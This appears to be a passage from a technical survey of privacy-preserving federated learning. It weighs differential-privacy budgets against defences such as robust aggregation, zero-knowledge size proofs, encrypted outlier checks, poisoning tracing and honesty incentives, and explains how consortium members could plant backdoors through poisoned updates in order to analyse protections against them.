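*A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a federated model of heart disease risk with an ε of about 13.4. The paper argues that an ε below 1 typically makes such models no better than guessing, and that values between 10 and 15 are widely accepted in federated learning, where the main aim is to stop the server from reconstructing exact records. The first claim doesn't hold for every task, since the model of zeros and ones was 97% accurate at an ε of 0.63. Accepting values between 10 and 15 also means giving up any useful guarantee against membership inference. At ε = 13.4, the formula would allow an attack to identify 66% of the patients in the training data while wrongly flagging only one in a million people outside it.

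High values of ε are also common outside research. The same paper gives an ε of about 8 for Apple's phone keyboard and 17.14 for the 2020 United States census, and Lowy and colleagues note that companies often use 7 or more. These figures can't be compared by size alone, because an ε for one record is a weaker guarantee than the same ε for everything a person contributes.

Google has changed how it trains models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes a system that does the central part of the training in trusted execution environments. Training used to depend on which phones were available, but the new system can use the collected data on whatever schedule gives the best privacy guarantee. Google reports that its models now train faster and are more accurate at a lower ε than before.

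Outsiders can also verify the guarantee for the first time, instead of trusting Google's server to add the noise. However, this kind of verification depends on the hardware's attestations, and in 2025 researchers with physical access to some processors forged them.

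## Checking contributions that must stay hidden

Robust aggregation works by comparing updates, but secure aggregation hides them, and privacy noise makes even honest ones look different.

In the example with four honest owners and an attacker who sends −9, secure aggregation would show the server only the sum, −5. Five honest owners who each sent −1 would produce the same total, so no calculation on the sum can reveal the attacker.

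However, the server can check the updates without seeing them. Cryptographic protocols can let it learn only the median, or only that every update is below a certain size. These protocols slow the check but don't make the updates less accurate. Noise, by contrast, changes the updates before anyone can check them.

### Noise can be larger than the update

Suppose a model has a million parameters, the owners limit each update to length 1, and each owner adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every parameter. Each owner's noise then has a length of about √(1,000,000 × 0.01²) = 10. This puts two honest updates about 14 apart, when they could be at most 2 apart without noise.

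One attacker among five owners can leave out the noise and send an update of length 10 in whatever direction does the most harm. The update's length and its distance from the other updates look normal. After averaging, it moves the model by 2 in that direction, while the four honest owners together could move it by at most 0.8.

With more owners, familiar rules such as the median and Krum can even do more harm than the plain average. Suppose ten of 100 owners are attackers who each send the same update of length 10, spread evenly over the parameters. The plain average moves by 1 in their direction, but the median moves by about 1.4. Krum, which favors updates close to others, would probably select the attackers' update because all ten copies are identical.

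A rule that looks for the direction in which the updates vary most would detect these ten attackers, because the variance along their direction is about 9, while noise alone gives a variance of about 1 in any direction. The rule doesn't help against the single attacker among five, because each honest owner's noise is also a vector of length 10 in its own direction.

### What privacy and robustness cost together

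*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much accuracy owners must give up to have both privacy and protection against poisoning. In its setting, n owners hold m records each and train a model with d parameters. Of these owners, f (fewer than half) may send anything. The server is honest-but-curious. The owners can't communicate with one another, so each must make its own messages differentially private at the level of single records.

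Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the training error is then at least

d / (ε² n m²) + (f / n) × 1 / (ε² m²) + (f / n) × G²

The first term is the error caused by privacy alone. It grows with the number of parameters, because each one needs noise, and falls quickly as owners contribute more records. The last term is the error caused by robustness alone, where G² measures how much the honest owners differ. The middle term is the extra error from requiring both. The proof of this term shows that any private and robust method can be used to estimate one owner's average, and privacy already limits how accurate that estimate can be.

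The proof uses the simplest possible training task, estimating an average. It also requires a very small ε, at most about 0.03 for five owners with 1,000 records each. Allouah and colleagues say that a slightly weaker bound would hold without this condition, and they prove the middle term separately for any ε below 1.

The formula shows a milder conflict than the word "trilemma" suggests. Its middle term is f / d times the first, so with one attacker and a million parameters it adds only a millionth to the error caused by privacy. Privacy and robustness each increase the error, but combining them need not increase it much further.

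This result requires a suitable rule for combining the updates. With the median, the paper's guarantee has an extra factor of d in the middle term, which makes that term f times as large as the first. The paper's own rule considers every group of n − f updates, measures the variation along the direction in which each group varies most, and averages the group with the smallest such variation. For certain well-behaved convex losses, the guarantee with this rule matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. The number of groups grows quickly, from five with five owners and one attacker to about 17 trillion with 100 owners and ten attackers.

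The conflict between privacy and robustness also depends on the server being untrusted. According to the same paper, other researchers have shown that the two help each other when a trusted server collects the updates and adds the noise.

### Noise that cancels out

In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) drop the assumption that owners share nothing with one another. In their method, CafCor, each pair of owners shares a secret random seed, as in secure aggregation. The pair uses the seed to generate noise, which one owner adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each owner may also add independent noise.

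CafCor's noise, unlike the masks in secure aggregation, is only as large as differential privacy requires, so the server can still search the updates for outliers. Most of the noise cancels in the sum. Some remains when the server removes an attacker's update, because that update contained noise that would have cancelled part of the noise in each honest owner's update.

The server's filter avoids testing trillions of groups of updates by giving each update a weight, which starts at 1. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most, reduces the weights of those furthest out in that direction, and repeats this until the total weight falls below n − 2f. It then returns the weighted average from the step with the least variation.

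For a guarantee that protects whole owners, the main part of the error is of the order of

(f + 1) × d / (n² ε²)

Without shared seeds, CafCor's error would be d / (n ε²), and with a trusted server it would be d / (n² ε²). Shared seeds reduce the error to about 6% of what it would be without them when there are 100 owners and five attackers, but only to 40% with five owners and one attacker, so a small consortium gains much less.

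In tests with 100 owners, five of them malicious, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits and 72% on pictures of clothing. These results were as good as training with a trusted server and no attackers. Adding noise without shared seeds kept accuracy at around 30% or less. When the malicious owners told the server their seeds, accuracy on the digits fell by 8%.

These tests provide little evidence about strong privacy, because ε was between 26.4 and 39.6. Even at 26.4, the definition allows one owner's data to make a result almost 300 billion times as likely. The owners in these tests also had similar data, which makes attackers easier to find.

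If owners can check the updates before adding any noise, they avoid much of this problem. With secure multi-party computation (MPC), they could check the exact updates without revealing them, sum those that pass, and add noise once to the total.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An owner can use one to show that its hidden update stays within a size limit. In the example with five owners, a limit of 1.5 stops the attacker from sending −9. The lowest value it can send is −1.5, which makes the average 0.5 instead of −1. If the server weights updates by record count, the limit has to apply after weighting, because otherwise the attacker can get around it by claiming more records.

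*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) combines such proofs with secure aggregation. Each owner publishes a commitment to every number in its update, which fixes the number without revealing it. The server can add up all owners' commitments, and each owner proves that its committed numbers are small enough.

Limiting the length of the whole update takes more work. The owner has to prove that the squares of its numbers add up to less than the limit, but cryptographic arithmetic wraps around. For example, if the arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, the square of 10 is 100, which becomes 0, so an attacker could send 10 and appear to have sent 0. RoFL therefore also makes the owner prove that each number is small.

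For 8,192 parameters, with a limit on each one, an owner took 5.5 seconds to create the proof and the server took 0.57 seconds to check it. Since the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, creating a proof for a million parameters would take an owner about 11 minutes per round on the same machine.

The server can save time by checking a random sample of each update's parameters, which it picks after the owners have committed to their updates. If 1% of an update's parameters break the limit, checking 1,000 of them misses the violation only about four times in 100,000. But if an attacker changes just ten parameters in a million, the same check catches it only 1% of the time. Sampling doesn't work for limits on an update's total length, because a single oversized number can make the sum of squares wrap around.

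Later protocols are faster or harder to disrupt. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reports less than 80 seconds of computation per owner for updates of 250,000 numbers. In a talk on *ACORN*, Li explains that an owner can also prove how many of its numbers are not zero, which limits how many parameters it changes. *Armadillo* ensures that the server always obtains the sum of the valid updates, so an attacker can't stop a round by sending an invalid one.

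*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lets the server apply almost any check on individual updates. For example, it can require an update to point in roughly the same direction as one calculated from clean public data. Each owner splits its update and a proof that the update passes into secret shares and sends them to the other owners, who verify the proof together without seeing the update.

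With 100 owners, 10 of them malicious, a round took 2.4 seconds when updates were compressed to 1,000 numbers and 20.5 seconds when they were compressed to 10,000. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the compression lowered accuracy by about 7%. All four checks tested also needed a clean public dataset to set their thresholds, and drug companies or banks may not have one.

The theorem requires the number of malicious owners to be less than (n − 1) / 3, rounded down, where n is the total number of owners. A group therefore needs at least seven members before the theorem covers even one attacker, so a consortium of five gets no guarantee.

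Some systems avoid this burden on the owners by using several servers. *SCIF*, by Su, Bangalore and colleagues, points out that when a server is malicious, existing protocols of this kind mainly protect privacy and don't guarantee that the server has rejected invalid inputs.

### Running a robust rule on encrypted updates

A size limit can't replace a comparison between owners' updates, because a small update can still point in a harmful direction. Two servers can make the comparison under MPC, but it takes a lot of computation. Krum, for example, needs the distance between every pair of updates, which takes about 5.5 billion secret multiplications per round with 32 owners and 11 million parameters.

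In *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) reduce the work by comparing short summaries of the updates. Their framework, ABBR, calculates each number in a summary by randomly adding or subtracting each parameter. When the data is secret-shared, each server can do this without exchanging messages.

Suppose two updates differ by 3 in one parameter and by 4 in another, so their squared distance is 3² + 4² = 25. Each number in their summaries then differs by 7 or by 1, depending on the random signs. The squares of these differences, 49 and 1, average 25. With a few thousand numbers per summary, the average squared difference is almost always close to the true squared distance. The servers use the summaries to choose which updates to keep and then add up those updates in full.

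The table shows the resources used in one round for a network with 11 million parameters and a version of Krum that averages several updates. The data amounts refer to what the two servers send each other.

| Owners | Time, full updates | Time, summaries | Data, full updates | Data, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 minutes | 10 seconds | 196 GB | 0.2 GB |
| 8 | 16 minutes | 25 seconds | 911 GB | 0.3 GB |
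| 32 | 4.1 hours | 2.2 minutes | 16,141 GB | 3.7 GB |

At these speeds, the checks for eight owners over 500 rounds would take about three and a half hours instead of more than five days. This makes encrypted robust aggregation realistic for a consortium training a medium-sized model.

The summaries hardly weakened the defence. In most tests, accuracy and how often backdoors succeeded were about the same as with full updates. Zhang and colleagues ran these attack tests without encryption to save time, but this should make little difference to which updates the defence chooses.

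ABBR can't run the median or the trimmed mean, because these rules are applied to each parameter separately and a summary mixes the parameters together. It also assumes that both servers follow the protocol and don't share what they know. A malicious server could add errors to the multiplications, as in the attacks on passively secure training, and change which owners pass the check.

### Proving how the update was made

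An owner could instead prove that it produced its update by running the agreed training program on a fixed dataset. This would rule out forged updates and, as Helen does, new records invented for each round.

Proofs about the records themselves can catch some mistakes. If every hospital has to prove that its blood sugar levels lie between 20 and 1,000 milligrams per decilitre, a hospital that measures in millimoles per litre will fail, because its typical value is about 5. But an attacker can still pass by choosing false values within the range.

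Proofs about a model's quality can mislead if the company being audited knows the test data in advance. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, studied companies that prove to an auditor that a secret model is accurate, fair or differentially private. The cryptography ensures that the company tested the model it committed to. But a company that knows the test data can choose training data that make an honestly trained model pass the test and fail elsewhere. One such model was over 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind.

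The researchers examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. The proofs were mathematically sound in each case, but the schemes didn't ensure that the test data were independent of the model. The remedy is to test on data that the company couldn't have known when it trained the model.

An owner in a consortium has less power than this company, which chooses all the training data. But the same problem arises if the consortium accepts only updates that do well on a shared test set. An owner who knows the test set can prepare records that produce a passing update. Keeping the test set secret won't reveal a backdoor unless the set contains the trigger.

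### An owner who trains correctly on false records

None of these methods reliably stops an owner who invents records and then follows every instruction. Training correctly on false records usually produces an update of ordinary size, so the owner can still prove that its size is within the limit.

Lycklama and colleagues measured what such an owner can still do. The server picked 30 owners per round to train on handwritten digits in one test, and 40 to train on CIFAR-10 photographs in the other. One of the selected owners was malicious in every round. Without a size limit, the attacker could plant a backdoor in a single round by enlarging its update 30 or 100 times. Limiting each update to 1.5 times the median length prevented this.

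The limit also kept a patient attacker's success rate below 10% throughout training when the attacker wanted the model to misclassify common inputs, such as ordinary sevens or green cars. But when the attacker chose rare inputs, such as sevens with a crossbar or one airline's aeroplanes, the success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 rounds on the photographs.

Rare inputs are easier targets because the other owners have few examples that would correct the model. An attacker can also make a common input rare by adding a trigger to it. Forging updates helped less with rare inputs than in attacks that rely on enlarged updates. Lycklama and colleagues call false records "similarly effective" on rare inputs, but they mean only that the records' success was within 50% of that of forged updates.

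The researchers consider patient attackers unlikely in large networks of phones. But in a five-company consortium, each member has far more weight in every round than the roughly 3% the attacker had in these tests.

A robust rule under encryption has a better chance, because it compares the owners' contributions with one another. In the tests of ABBR, a fifth of the owners in each round were malicious, and a backdoor attack using rare inputs worked only 3% to 4% of the time under three of the four rules. But even with encryption, the rules are still weak when honest owners' data differ a lot. An attacker can then hide, and a rule can exclude an honest owner such as a specialist hospital.

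An owner who trains correctly on poisoned records can produce a valid proof of correct training. The proof still has some value because it blocks forged updates, which are generally more effective than poisoned records against deep networks. To prove that the records are true, an owner would need evidence from outside the computation, such as a laboratory's digital signature on each test result.

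### Tracing a mistake to its source

If a poisoned model makes a suspicious mistake after training, the owners can try to find out whose data caused it. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama et al., 2024) describes a way to do this under MPC, so nobody has to reveal any records.

Suppose a jointly trained model approves a fraudulent payment. UTrace calculates what change to the parameters would make the model more confident in this wrong answer. It then compares the direction of that change with the direction in which each training record moved the parameters. A record that moved them in a similar direction probably contributed to the mistake.

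Each owner's score depends on its most relevant records. For example, if ten of an owner's 1,000 records are poisoned and have a similarity of 0.9, while the rest have a similarity of 0, the average over all records is 0.009, but the average over the top ten is 0.9. The system saves compressed gradients during training so that it can trace mistakes after the owners have left or deleted their data.

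An earlier method, Camel, approximately removes each owner's data from the model in turn and checks whether the mistake disappears. This works if a single owner is responsible. If two owners supplied the same poisoned records, removing one owner's copy leaves the other's in place, so the mistake remains and neither owner appears responsible. UTrace can give both a high score because it measures each owner's influence directly.

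Rose and colleagues tested UTrace against ten poisoning attacks on four datasets of images, text and malware. They report that it was effective even when little of the data was poisoned or the attackers had divided the poisoned data among several owners. The method assumes that attackers control only a minority of the owners and servers, and that the people who report mistakes are honest.

A high score shows influence but doesn't prove intent. If a bank recorded fraudulent payments as legitimate by mistake, its records would affect the model in the same way as an attacker's. UTrace also can't help until somebody notices that the model has made a mistake, which may never happen with a backdoor that the attacker uses only once.

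Tracing may itself create a small privacy risk. UTrace reports scores only for whole owners, because scores for single records could reveal who was in the training data. But someone who submitted a patient's file as a supposed mistake and saw the ranking of owners might still learn which hospital has the most similar records.

### When honesty pays

Companies that train a model together may also compete for customers, so one can gain if the others' models get worse. Dorner and colleagues analyse this as a game in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (2023) and find that rational competitors may distort their updates so strongly that nobody learns anything useful. They propose mechanisms that make honesty the better choice.

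For example, five banks might each estimate the same number, such as one parameter of a fraud model, and agree to use the average. If one bank adds s to its honest estimate, the average moves by s / 5. That bank knows what it added, so it can subtract s / 5 from its own copy. The other four banks can't, so their squared error rises by s² / 25 on average.

If the bank gains €100,000 for each unit of its rivals' squared error, it earns €100,000 by adding 5 and €400,000 by adding 10. Without a penalty, the bank always earns more by telling a bigger lie.

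Suppose each bank has to pay c times the squared difference between its estimate and the average of the other four. If the honest estimates differ only by chance, adding s raises the expected payment by c × s². A bank gains 100,000 × s² / 25 = 4,000 × s² from the lie, so lying loses money on average whenever c is more than €4,000. The banks could calculate the payments under MPC without revealing the estimates. The penalty also gives an honest owner a reason to check its units before training.

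To set c, the group must know roughly how much a member gains from its rivals' errors. A penalty also does little against an owner whose poisoned update looks much like the others', or against an outsider who has broken into a member's system and doesn't have to pay. In a network of phones, the group may have no one to collect the penalty from.

The penalty also works badly when honest owners' estimates differ. Suppose c is €5,000 and one bank's true estimate is 3 above the average of the others because it serves different customers. The bank pays €45,000 for telling the truth and nothing for copying what it expects the others to report. The rare-disease hospital would face the same choice, and if it copied the other hospitals, they would lose the data they had hoped to gain from it.
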